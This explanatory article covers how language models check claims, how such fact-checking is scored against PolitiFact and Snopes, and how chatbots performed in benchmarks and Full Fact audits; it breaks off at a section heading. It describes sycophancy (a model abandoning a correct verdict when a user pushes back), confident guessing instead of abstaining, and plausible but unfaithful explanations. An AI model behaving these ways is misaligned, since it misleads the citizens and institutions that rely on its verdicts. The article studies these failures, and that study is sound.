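# Language models as fact-checkers in public institutions: reliability, sycophancy and automated authority

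## How a language model checks a claim

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true and publishing the answer. Newspapers check their own articles before printing them. Specialised organisations, such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States, check politicians' statements and posts that spread online. Automated fact-checking uses software for part or all of this work. Today that software is usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a text with likely words. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. A claim is a statement about the world that someone can check against evidence. A verdict is the label a claim receives after checking, such as true, misleading or false.

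### Origins and demand

A professional fact-check can take hours or days because a journalist has to search many sources, judge how reliable each one is and compare them, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). In 2014, Vlachos and Riedel proposed splitting the job into steps that a computer could attempt one at a time. ClaimBuster, a system from 2017, combined four such steps. It gathered documents, spotted claims in them, compared each claim with those that fact-checkers had already handled, and looked for evidence (Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga, *Automated Fact-Checking*, 2021). A content analysis cited in *Show Me the Work* (2025) found that only 31% of papers aiming to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence. Language models then made the separate steps optional, since a user can type a question in ordinary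 words and get a verdict with reasons in one reply.

Demand for such replies grew while human fact-checking declined. In early 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, decided to end its US programme of having outside fact-checkers review posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of censorship. PolitiFact, one of the partners, replied that only Meta had ever had the power to remove posts, and that Meta had exempted politicians' speech from checking. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The International Fact-Checking Network (2026) surveyed 141 organisations and found that coverage had fallen in every topic category.

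Meta's replacement is Community Notes, in which ordinary users write and rate corrections. In September 2026 the company began testing it in Latin America and suggested that its work with traditional fact-checkers could end, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Many people now ask a chatbot instead. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.56 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, as Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check? True!*.

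### One claim, step by step

In March 2022, when American petrol prices were at a record high, social media users claimed that members of Congress had just given themselves a 21% pay raise. Three fact-checking organisations checked the claim, which is a good example of what makes each step difficult.

Someone first has to choose the claim. PolitiFact picked an Instagram post that Meta's programme had flagged. Fact-checkers generally ask whether evidence could settle a statement and whether the public would care about the answer. Guo and colleagues give "cubist art is beautiful" as an example of a statement that evidence can't settle, and "water is wet" as one the public wouldn't care to have checked. Software can sort a stream of posts by these tests. With a chatbot, the user chooses the claim, and the model receives it in the user's own wording, including any slant.

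The model may then split a complex claim into smaller ones. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) sets out a procedure in which a model does this, runs a Google search, and uses the results to write a justification and a verdict. For the pay raise, the smaller claims would be that members' salaries rose, that something in the spending bill rose by 21%, and that the two increases were the same.

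The evidence was fairly easy to find here because the documents were public. Curet (2022), in *Claim is false that members of Congress got a pay raise*, used committee summaries of the bill and reports from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. Members had earned $174,000 a year since 2009, and the bill kept their pay frozen. The allowance that members of the House of Representatives use to pay for staff, rent and travel rose 21%, from about $640 million to $774.4 million.

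Weighing the evidence is harder than finding it. The figure in the claim is correct, and an official document supports it, but the word "pay" is wrong. A model that looks only for "Congress" and "21%" in a trustworthy source will find both and may call the claim true. The claim is also harder to judge because the bigger budgets would probably raise the pay of members' staff, as FactCheck.org pointed out in *Spending Bill Includes Pay Raise for Staffers, Not Members of Congress*.

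The model then gives a verdict, choosing a label from the list in its instructions. Human fact-checkers also work with different labels. PolitiFact rated the claim False, while Snopes, in *Did Congress 'Give Itself a 21% Raise' in 2022?*, set out the same facts and rated it Mostly False. If the list allows it, the model can also abstain, or decline to give a verdict, because the evidence is insufficient. For automated systems, Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", since most of these systems don't check whether their sources are reliable, only whether a claim fits them.

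The last step is to explain the verdict. Human fact-checkers do this because the word "false" alone persuades few people. Research on models has moved from labels to short justifications and now, as *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes, to complete fact-checking articles. Guo and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which convince readers, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the system reached its verdict. A model can write a convincing account of the congressional budget to support a label that it reached in some other way.

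### Memory, web search and curated retrieval

Where a model gets its evidence depends on its set-up. In the simplest set-up, the model receives only the claim and answers from what it retained of its training text. For the 2022 pay raise, that could include all three fact-checks. It could also include an article in the right-wing FrontPage Magazine, whose headline said that Congress "Just Gave Itself a 21% Raise" and which spread widely on Facebook as a screenshot. The reader cannot tell which of these shaped the answer. The training text contains nothing about a bill that passed this morning, but the model may still produce an answer.

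The other two set-ups add retrieval, which means finding documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. With web search, the documents come from the open internet, so the model can deal with recent events. However, the search also returns the FrontPage headline alongside the fact-checks, and the model has to choose between them. The result then depends a lot on the model's instructions. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) prints the instructions its model followed when checking posts on X. The model had to find the post and identify its author, read the replies for signs that the post was a joke, search both the web and X for sources that confirm or refute it, and return an empty result if the evidence was insufficient. A chatbot with web search may take all of these steps or very few of them.

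Curated retrieval draws on a collection that people choose and maintain. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares it with memory and web search across 15 models, most of them now a generation or more old. A language model summarised each of 24,451 articles from PolitiFact's archive, and software turned each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects have similar numbers. For each new claim, the system added the three, six or nine summaries with the closest numbers to the model's input. The right summary was among the three closest for 96% of claims, and the models' scores rose steeply.

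DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information and can reason over it well enough once they have it, but their experiment does not fully support this. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, so a model that found the right summary could copy the verdict without weighing any evidence. The experiment is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a model with a good archive can find a professional verdict and repeat it. This is close to claim matching, which *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) describes as a way to avoid checking the same claim twice.

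Even matching a claim to a published fact-check can go wrong. In December 2024 the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration project to cut spending, said on X that a stopgap bill would give lawmakers a raise of about $69,000. PolitiFact found that most salaries would go up by about $6,600. A system that retrieved this article to answer a question about 2022 would have accurate facts about the wrong bill. A curated collection also has no entry for a claim that nobody has checked yet, and people have to keep adding to it. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, complains that AI-generated summaries are among the things undercutting fact-checkers' business. If she is right, AI is helping to make it harder to maintain the archive that helps language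 models most.

In all three set-ups the model answers in the same fluent, assured prose. It writes wrong sentences the same way it writes right ones, by choosing likely words. "The bill raised members' salaries by 21%" and "the bill raised members' office budgets by 21%" are equally good English, so a reader can't tell from the grammar which to believe. Giving the model the source reduces this problem but does not remove it. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that tests whether models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document they have just been given. On 22 October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, all worse than GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Readers can check an answer more easily if it includes a link, but only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied gave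 a link or named a source. Most of the others referred to unnamed reports or searches.

### Scoring a verdict

To measure how often a model is right, researchers generally compare its verdict on each claim with a reference verdict, the one professional fact-checkers gave the same claim. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims on which the two verdicts match.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look false. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found that only about 11% of PolitiFact's articles rated the claim True or Mostly True. If a researcher counts those claims as true and all the others as false, a program that always answers "false" will be about 89% accurate.

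For this reason many studies report a measure called macro F1. For each label it takes precision (of the claims that the model gave this label, the share that deserved it) and recall (of the claims that deserved the label, the share that the model caught), and combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of these values over all labels. The lazy program gets 0.94 for "false" and 0 for "true", so its macro F1 is 0.47. Abstentions are hard to score this way. DeVerna and colleagues let models answer "Not Enough Information", but PolitiFact has no such verdict, so they left that label out of the average and analysed it separately.

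Any such score takes the reference verdict as correct, and the pay raise shows the trouble with that. A model that answers "Mostly False" is right by Snopes and wrong by PolitiFact, although the two organisations agree on every fact that matters. Inter-checker agreement, meaning how often two human fact-checkers give the same claim the same verdict, tells us how common this is. Lee and colleagues found 749 claims that Snopes had checked and PolitiFact had checked too. The labels were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6%. The authors then went through the other 228 by hand. In 98 cases the two organisations simply used different rating scales, in 59 they stressed different aspects of the claim, and in 57 the claims were similar but not the same. They found a single real contradiction. (The pay raise is one of their examples, though they print its two labels the wrong way round.)

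If PolitiFact's verdicts are the reference, Snopes would therefore score only about 70% on the claims both have checked. A model with the same score may have made no serious mistakes. A model that scores 90% has probably learned or looked up how PolitiFact in particular labels claims, which curated retrieval from PolitiFact's archive makes possible. Exact-match scoring also penalizes a model equally for rating a False claim Mostly False and for rating it True, though only the second error matters much to the public.

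Other comparisons suggest that professional fact-checkers agree more on whether a statement is true than on how deceptive it is. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact's and the Washington Post's ratings of statements by Donald Trump, and found no disagreement on truth but only moderate agreement on the degree of deception. These studies are limited to claims that two organisations both chose to check. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both.

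Agreement seems lower on material that fact-checkers did not choose. Wack and Warren report that Renault and colleagues hired three professionals to rate 188 posts that X users had asked a chatbot about. The professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok agreed with them almost as often, at 57.9%. Ordinary posts are probably vaguer than the claims in published fact-checks, and such low agreement among professionals limits what any score on these posts can mean.

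### Users, operators and institutions

Tests usually give a model one claim at a time, with no prior conversation. In ordinary use, other things also influence the answer, such as the system prompt. This is the set of standing instructions given by the operator (the ministry, platform or other body that deploys the model), and the user usually cannot see it. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, the system prompt defined the task and listed the permitted labels, and the claim followed as a separate message. A ministry could use its system prompt to restrict a model to the ministry's own documents, or to forbid it to abstain.

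The user can also sway a model's verdict. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user beyond what the evidence warrants, and developers probably encourage it when they train models on people's ratings of answers. Suppose a model has correctly said that congressional salaries stayed frozen, and the user replies, "No, I read the bill, they got 21%." Withdrawing the verdict at this point would be sycophantic, but changing it would be right if the user had produced a law that really did raise salaries. To tell these cases apart, the model has to check the user's claim. Verification cost is the amount of work it must do to find out that such a claim is wrong. One search may be enough for the salary of a member of Congress, while a disputed figure deep in a 2,700-page bill takes much more work.

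The corresponding human weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Automated authority is the standing that a model's answer gains when an institution issues it, acts on it or lets it settle a dispute. The answer then has consequences, though it may be identical to what the same model would have told someone at home, and no more accurate.

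How an answer gains that standing depends on the role an institution gives the model. A model can help an official, for instance by checking the 21% figure for a briefing note. The official can read the bill before signing anything, so the main danger is automation bias. A model can also answer the public in the institution's name, as a chatbot on a government website does. No official reads the answer before it goes out, and the citizen has good reason to trust it and often no easy way to check it.

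People can also treat a model as the arbiter of a public dispute without a decision by any public body. On X, a user can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer within seconds. Anyone arguing about the post can then quote that answer as settling the dispute.

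## Tests against professional fact-checkers' verdicts

Chatbots' answers are a poor way to settle disputes unless they are usually right. One way to test this is to ask models about claims that professionals have already checked. DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's archive, dating from 2007 to 2024. Each model received one claim at a time, with the name of whoever made it, and tried to predict PolitiFact's verdict. It could choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from True down to Pants on Fire (false and ridiculous), or reply that it did not have enough information.

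DeVerna and colleagues published the study at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but they tested no model newer than March 2025. The exact scores therefore matter less now than what separated the good scores from the bad ones.

### Answers from memory

Without any documents to read, the nine standard models had macro F1 scores, which average one score per label, between 0.14 and 0.32. The study's worst result came from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, without documents, and its best came from OpenAI's GPT-4o with both web search and summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

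| PolitiFact's verdict | Number of claims | F1, worst result | F1, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 639 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Mostly True | 910 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Half True | 907 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Mostly False | 929 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| False | 1,931 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Pants on Fire | 821 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Average (macro F1) | | 0.14 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o almost never used Pants on Fire wrongly, so its precision for that label was 1.00, but it found only 64% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated that way. Its F1, shown in the last column, is therefore 2 × 1.00 × 0.64 / (1.00 + 0.64) = 0.78. Llama overused Mostly False, applying it to more than 4,000 of the 6,137 claims. It therefore caught 78% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated Mostly False, but only 17% of the claims it labelled Mostly False had that rating. It hardly ever answered True or Half True, and scored zero on both.

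The plain share of matching verdicts was also poor. A program that answered "False" every time would have agreed with PolitiFact on 31% of these claims. GPT-4o from memory agreed on 27%, and of the nine standard models only Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the program, with 32%. (Macro F1 is harsher on the program and gives it 0.08, since it gets nothing for five of the six labels.)

Choosing among six labels is harder than choosing between two, though. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work by Hoes and colleagues, in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only choices were true and false. On the six-label scale, it got between 10% and 47% right, depending on the label. A model that can roughly tell true claims from false ones may still be very bad at separating Mostly False from Half True, and a six-label score mixes the two abilities.

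Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored only 0.06 higher on average. OpenAI's o1 reached 0.38, the highest score from memory, while Google's reasoning model scored slightly below its standard counterpart. We would expect this if the models lacked the relevant facts, because more reasoning can't supply a figure that a model never learned, such as the budget for congressional offices.

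Web search supplied some of the missing facts, but it helped only OpenAI's models. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.76 and its smaller version's from 0.23 to 0.57, while both Gemini models got slightly worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may have made little use of the search results. GPT-4o gave at least one link for 64% of claims, and for 46% it linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. Much of its improvement probably came from finding PolitiFact's published verdicts. A chatbot that finds a good fact-check and passes it on is useful to an ordinary user, but 0.76 is too high an estimate of how well GPT-4o would do on claims without a published fact-check.

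### Looking up an existing verdict

The largest gains came with curated retrieval, which added summaries of PolitiFact's articles to the input. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.90 without web search, and scores across the study rose by 233% on average.

The results suggest that the models mostly copied the verdict at the end of each summary. Three summaries worked almost as well as nine, as expected if a single article contains the answer, and the year of the fact-check made little difference. With six summaries, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact on 86% of claims. When it chose one of the six labels, it was nearly always right, with an average precision of 0.97, so most of the other 14% seem to have been abstentions, even though the right summary was in the input for 98% of claims. Weak models could not even copy reliably. Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.38 with the same six summaries.

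For a few claims in every hundred, the search did not find the right article. These cases are the closest the experiment comes to testing claims that nobody has checked yet. DeVerna and colleagues reasoned that a model should abstain in these cases, and they measured how well the models did so. Precision and recall were both low, because the models often abstained when they had the relevant article and often gave a verdict when it was missing.

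A stricter experiment would remove each claim's own article from the archive and leave the other 24,450 in place, so that a model had related facts but no verdict to copy. Without that step, the 0.90 is very weak evidence of how well a model can check a new claim. Looking up past verdicts is still useful because false claims recur, sometimes for years, and a public body with a well-kept archive could answer the repeats cheaply. It would need another way to check new claims.

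### The political leaning of cited sources

A tool that searches the web also selects the sources it relies on. DeVerna and colleagues examined the websites that the two searching GPT models cited. The models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government pages. PolitiFact was the most cited single source, and the top ten also included Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN.

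The researchers scored each site for reliability and political leaning. The reliability scores were ratings from 0 to 100 by NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. The leaning scores were based on who had shared links to the site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, and ranged from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The citations clustered at a reliability of 100 and a leaning of −0.3, which are PolitiFact's own scores. The cluster stayed on the left when the researchers removed PolitiFact from the data, and again when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with a different list.

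DeVerna and colleagues describe this as a strong liberal bias, but their measure doesn't support that conclusion because it records the politics of a site's audience, and a site that mostly Democrats share can be accurate. If reliable American news sites have mostly left-leaning readers, any tool that prefers reliable sources will show the same tilt. The paper mentions this possibility, along with bias in the models or in the search engines, but its data cannot separate the three. The tilt in sources also doesn't show that the verdicts were tilted. If a ministry published such answers, critics could still point to the links and call the tool partisan, even if every verdict was correct.

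### Claims in thirty languages

PolitiFact checks American politics in English. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, all now superseded, on 61,514 claims in 30 languages from fact-checkers around the world. The models answered from memory and could label each claim true, false or "no verdict". Misleading and partly false claims counted as false.

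GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but it also gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The accuracy can only refer to the claims it did answer, as the two figures add up to more than 100%. Recalculating the results as shares of all claims changes the picture:

| Model | No verdict | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% | 58% | 25% |
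| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 34% | 30% |

GPT-4o, the most accurate model, gave far fewer right verdicts than the older GPT-3.5, but also far fewer wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on what happens to the unanswered claims. If a human fact-checker checks them, GPT-4o is clearly the safest of the five models. On a public website with no human fact-checker, it would leave more than four in ten questions unanswered, and the operator would face some pressure to instruct it to answer anyway.

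Accuracy varied widely between languages. GPT-3.5, the model Saju and colleagues analysed most closely, had its highest error rates in Serbian (50%), Arabic (46%) and Polish (42%). With two possible answers, a 50% error rate is no better than chance. But the lowest rates were in Dutch (12.5%) and German (17%), so the model was not consistently worse outside English. Some of the variation may have causes other than language. For example, if fact-checkers in one country publish almost only debunkings, a model that leans towards "false" will have a low error rate in their language.

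All five models made more mistakes on claims worded as statements of fact than on claims worded as opinions, which is the result the paper's title refers to. GPT-4o was right on 65% of claims worded as fact and 79% of those worded as opinion. Saju and colleagues suspect that models judge partly by tone and plausibility, and so are more likely to rate a claim as true if its wording is sober rather than heated. Consistent with this, GPT-4o was right on 80% of claims published after the end of its training text but only 73% of older ones, which the training text could have covered. However, the claims up to 2020 came from one collection and the later ones mostly from another, so this gap may simply reflect different kinds of claims.

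If tone does matter, a model used by a public body would be more likely to miss a false statement written in the dry language of an official report than the same statement in capital letters.

### Newer models disagree with one another

Two experiments from 2026 tested much newer models on claims from the public. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) gave five set-ups 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform. The set-ups were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, the same Gemini with web search, and Sonar Pro, Perplexity's search-based model. Each had to answer True, Mostly True, Misleading or False. The answers differed on 672 claims, and on 211 at least one set-up answered True while another answered False.

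Kosta Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, a company that offers fact-checking and gains if people conclude that they can't rely on a single chatbot. However, the data are public, and the study doesn't claim that Lenz does better than the models. The study contains no reference verdicts, so it measures agreement between the models and can't show which one was right.

Jordanov argues that the disagreement still sets a minimum for error, because only one of the four labels can be correct for a given claim, so at least one model must be wrong wherever they differ. This assumes that the labels exclude one another, but they overlapped slightly. In kostaj's Hacker News thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, the commenter simonw pointed to the claim "All almonds are grown in the U.S. state of California," which four models called False and Claude called Misleading.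 Both labels seem defensible for a sentence that exaggerates something broadly true, and the instructions did not define the labels or let the models explain their choices.

Other features of the set-up would also produce disagreement. Three of the five models had no web access, although the claims were recent, and none could abstain. Two versions of Gemini shared the same underlying model, but only one had web access, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of the effect of searching. They gave different labels on 25% of claims, the lowest rate of disagreement between any two models in the study.

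In August, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) ran an improved version, reported in *Beyond Benchmarks*. All five models could now search the web, the instructions defined five labels, and the models gave their reasons before the verdict. The models were also newer (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research). They still failed to agree unanimously on 632 of 997 claims, but only 34 claims, or 3%, received both True and False verdicts, against 21% in the first version. Because the models, claims, labels and instructions had all changed, it is impossible to tell from these two studies how much each change contributed to the drop.

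The headline figure also makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because one dissenting model out of five is enough to break unanimity. In the second version, pairs of models gave identical labels on between 49% and 76% of claims. Snopes and PolitiFact, which use different rating scales, agreed on 69.6% of the claims that both had checked. Most pairs of models therefore agreed slightly less often than the two professional organisations did, on a set of claims that was probably less clear-cut. As with the human fact-checkers, disagreement was concentrated in the middle of the scale. When a majority of models chose True or False, the remaining models agreed about half the time. When the majority chose Mostly True, the rest agreed on only 5% of claims.

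Asking a model how sure it is does not help much. Jordanov and colleagues had each of five models rate its confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of all ratings were a 9 or a 10. They measured agreement among the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.77 for the verdicts and 0.44 for the confidence ratings. The ratings were still somewhat useful, since the models agreed far more often on claims where all five were confident. But a person using one chatbot sees only one rating, which will usually be high.

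### Guessing instead of abstaining

The Lenz experiments forced every model to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests current models' factual recall in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software, but allows them to decline any question. The test has 3,000 questions with open answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The test company, Artificial Analysis, reports how many questions a model gets right and, separately, what it calls the hallucination rate:

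hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. "Guessing rate" would be a better name. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was far lower for Google's models, at 4% for both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Carbon's rate at launch was 11%, as the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026).

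The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, not among all its answers. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right. With a guessing rate of 59%, it will answer about 148 of the remaining 250 wrongly and admit ignorance or answer partially on 102. A more cautious model that knows less might get 600 right, and with a rate of 4% it would answer only 16 of the remaining 400 wrongly. The first model knows more, but it also gives its user roughly nine times as many false statements. A low rate does not prove that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

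These quiz-like questions test memory, and a model with a good search tool would answer many more of them, so the figures don't translate into error rates for fact-checking. They do show that the best models on the market differ enormously in how readily they abstain, and that this has not simply improved with general ability. An operator buying the newest model can't assume that it will abstain readily.

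### When false claims are rare

A tool can do well in all of these tests and still raise mostly false alarms in use. The reason is arithmetic and isn't specific to language models.

Suppose a ministry uses a tool to screen 10,000 claims from online posts, and 5% of them are false. The tool catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It therefore flags 450 of the 500 false claims and 950 of the 9,500 true ones. Only 32% of the 1,400 flagged claims are false.

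The same tool gets quite different results on a set with more false claims. In the PolitiFact test, 60% of the claims had one of the three lowest ratings.

| Share of claims that are false | Flags per 10,000 claims | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,400 | 450 | 32% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |
| 60% | 5,800 | 5,400 | 93% |

The tool is the same in all three rows, with an accuracy of 90%. In the first row, that is less accurate than flagging nothing, because a tool that called every claim true would be right 95% of the time. For nine out of ten flags to be correct when only 5% of claims are false, the ministry would need a tool that wrongly flags about one true claim in 190 instead of one in ten.

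A citizen who asks a chatbot about one suspicious message is in a better position than the ministry, because people tend to ask about things that already look doubtful. Even so, their questions may include a much larger share of true claims than fact-checkers' archives do. In the second Lenz experiment, each of the five models rated between 60% and 73% of users' claims True or Mostly True. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, but the share in the PolitiFact set was only 25%. A tool's error rate on true claims could therefore matter a great deal to its users, even though it hardly affects the tool's score on a fact-checker's archive.

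### Claims that never reach the test

Researchers test models on only some of the claims that fact-checkers chose to check. Saju and colleagues began with about 94,500 claims and ended with 61,514. They dropped newer claims from publishers that were not on recognised lists of fact-checkers. They then used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to discard claims whose text had too little information to judge, and another 5,204 that depended on a picture or a video. They also left out any language with fewer than 100 claims. These decisions are sensible for a test of text-based models, but the results offer little guidance to someone who receives a doctored photograph or speaks one of the excluded languages.

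Claims in such tests are also often worded more cleanly than those chatbots receive in ordinary use. Lenz rewrites its users' submissions before passing them to any model. When one user typed "Canadian authorities are throwing Christians in jail for quoting the Bible!!!", Lenz turned it into a calm proposition, with a date, about whether Canadian authorities had jailed people for publicly quoting the Bible because of their beliefs.

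A more serious gap is that nearly all of these tests concern events on which the evidence has long been available, because a claim enters a fact-checker's archive only after somebody has checked it. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that their models might do worse on breaking news, where reports are incomplete and contradict one another. The British charity Full Fact has found serious errors in chatbots' answers about such news. A government would find a quick verdict most valuable in the first hours of an emergency, but a score from PolitiFact's archive is weakest as evidence of how a model would perform then.

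Disputed labels also affect the scores. In the best run of the PolitiFact test, GPT-4o missed about a third of the Pants on Fire claims and seems to have labelled most of those False. The two labels differ only in whether the false claim is also ridiculous, which is a matter of taste, whereas mistaking Mostly True for Mostly False could ruin someone's reputation. An operator deciding whether a model is fit for public use would do better to keep a separate count of errors that cross the line between true and false, and to have more than one fact-checker label the claims used for that count.

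## Audits of chatbots as the public meets them

Audits try to include what shapes a chatbot's answers in everyday use, such as the company's hidden instructions, the search tool and whichever model is running that day. Tests on archived claims leave out much of this. Investigators write questions the public might ask, put them to ChatGPT, Gemini or another consumer chatbot, save the answers and have people grade them. Some audits repeat the same questions for weeks. The results usually reach the public as a single percentage, such as 45% of answers about the news, 48% of voter guides or 90% of answers about elections. These figures measure very different things, and the 48% isn't an error rate.

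### Breaking news and pictures

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about online claims just before it published its articles on them. Reporters wrote a neutral question for each claim, put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and asked again after publication. The trial covered the early period that archive tests miss.

In the first five months Full Fact found 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Several models often got the same claim wrong, so those 33 entries contain 60 wrong answers, including 23 from Grok and nine from ChatGPT. Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

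Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 entries. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labelled an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. ChatGPT identified a video game clip as footage of Israel's missile defences, while Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Models also put genuine videos in the wrong place or year. Four of the five models misidentified a video of a march in September 2025 as showing a different march in May 2026.

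OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than image files. This probably affected the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale, which suggests that neither model had seen the picture. But people do paste links into chatbots, and a model that can't open one should abstain. The trial may have measured the models' tendency to guess as much as their ability to spot a fake, and someone who uploads the picture might get better answers.

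Full Fact listed only six errors after publication. Five were old errors that at least one model repeated. For example, two Gemini models again treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. In the sixth, which was new, Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then said he was not the mayor. On other claims, including the Ryanair picture, every model that had been wrong later answered correctly. The better answers often drew on Full Fact's articles, much as GPT-4o had drawn on PolitiFact's.

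Google complained that Full Fact had tested out-of-date Gemini models through a connection meant for software developers, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The complaint is partly fair, because Full Fact tested all the models this way and the consumer apps may behave differently. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to Google's newest generation at the time, gave seven of the 60 wrong answers. Google's retest is weak evidence, because the company ran it after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were probably already online for Gemini to find.

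### The same questions every day

Full Fact followed the trial with a more systematic benchmark and published the first report in October 2026. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff spent ten weeks asking leading models the same questions every day. They graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. There were five criteria:

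- factuality: whether the claims in the answer are accurate
- transparency: whether the answer cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the model gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings
- civic responsibility: whether the answer is balanced and avoids spreading misinformation

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. (The headline of Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026), an article that an AI assistant drafted and an editor checked, is harsher than these findings.) The models credited their sources unevenly, and one at some point stopped giving coherent answers.

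The most important weakness for public services was timeliness. Some answers presented an old rule or figure as current, which is a serious error when a person's entitlements depend on it. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes an earlier case. During the campaign, a chatbot gave £7,500 as the threshold above which parties must declare a donation, although it had risen to £11,180 the previous November. An outdated figure is hard to spot because it was once correct and many trustworthy pages still contain it.

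Several models also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Prescriptions, for example, are free in three of the four nations, but many adults in England pay for them, so "you have to pay" and "they're free" are each wrong for millions of people. Claims in PolitiFact's archive come with a speaker and a date, but when someone types "do I need ID to vote?", the model has to work out where they live and which election they mean. It would do better to ask the user or set out the differences.

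Asking daily is better than asking once, since a single round might produce unusually good or bad answers. But seventy answers to one question show quite precisely how a model handles that question and almost nothing about how it handles others. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year and promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full.

### News questions in 14 languages

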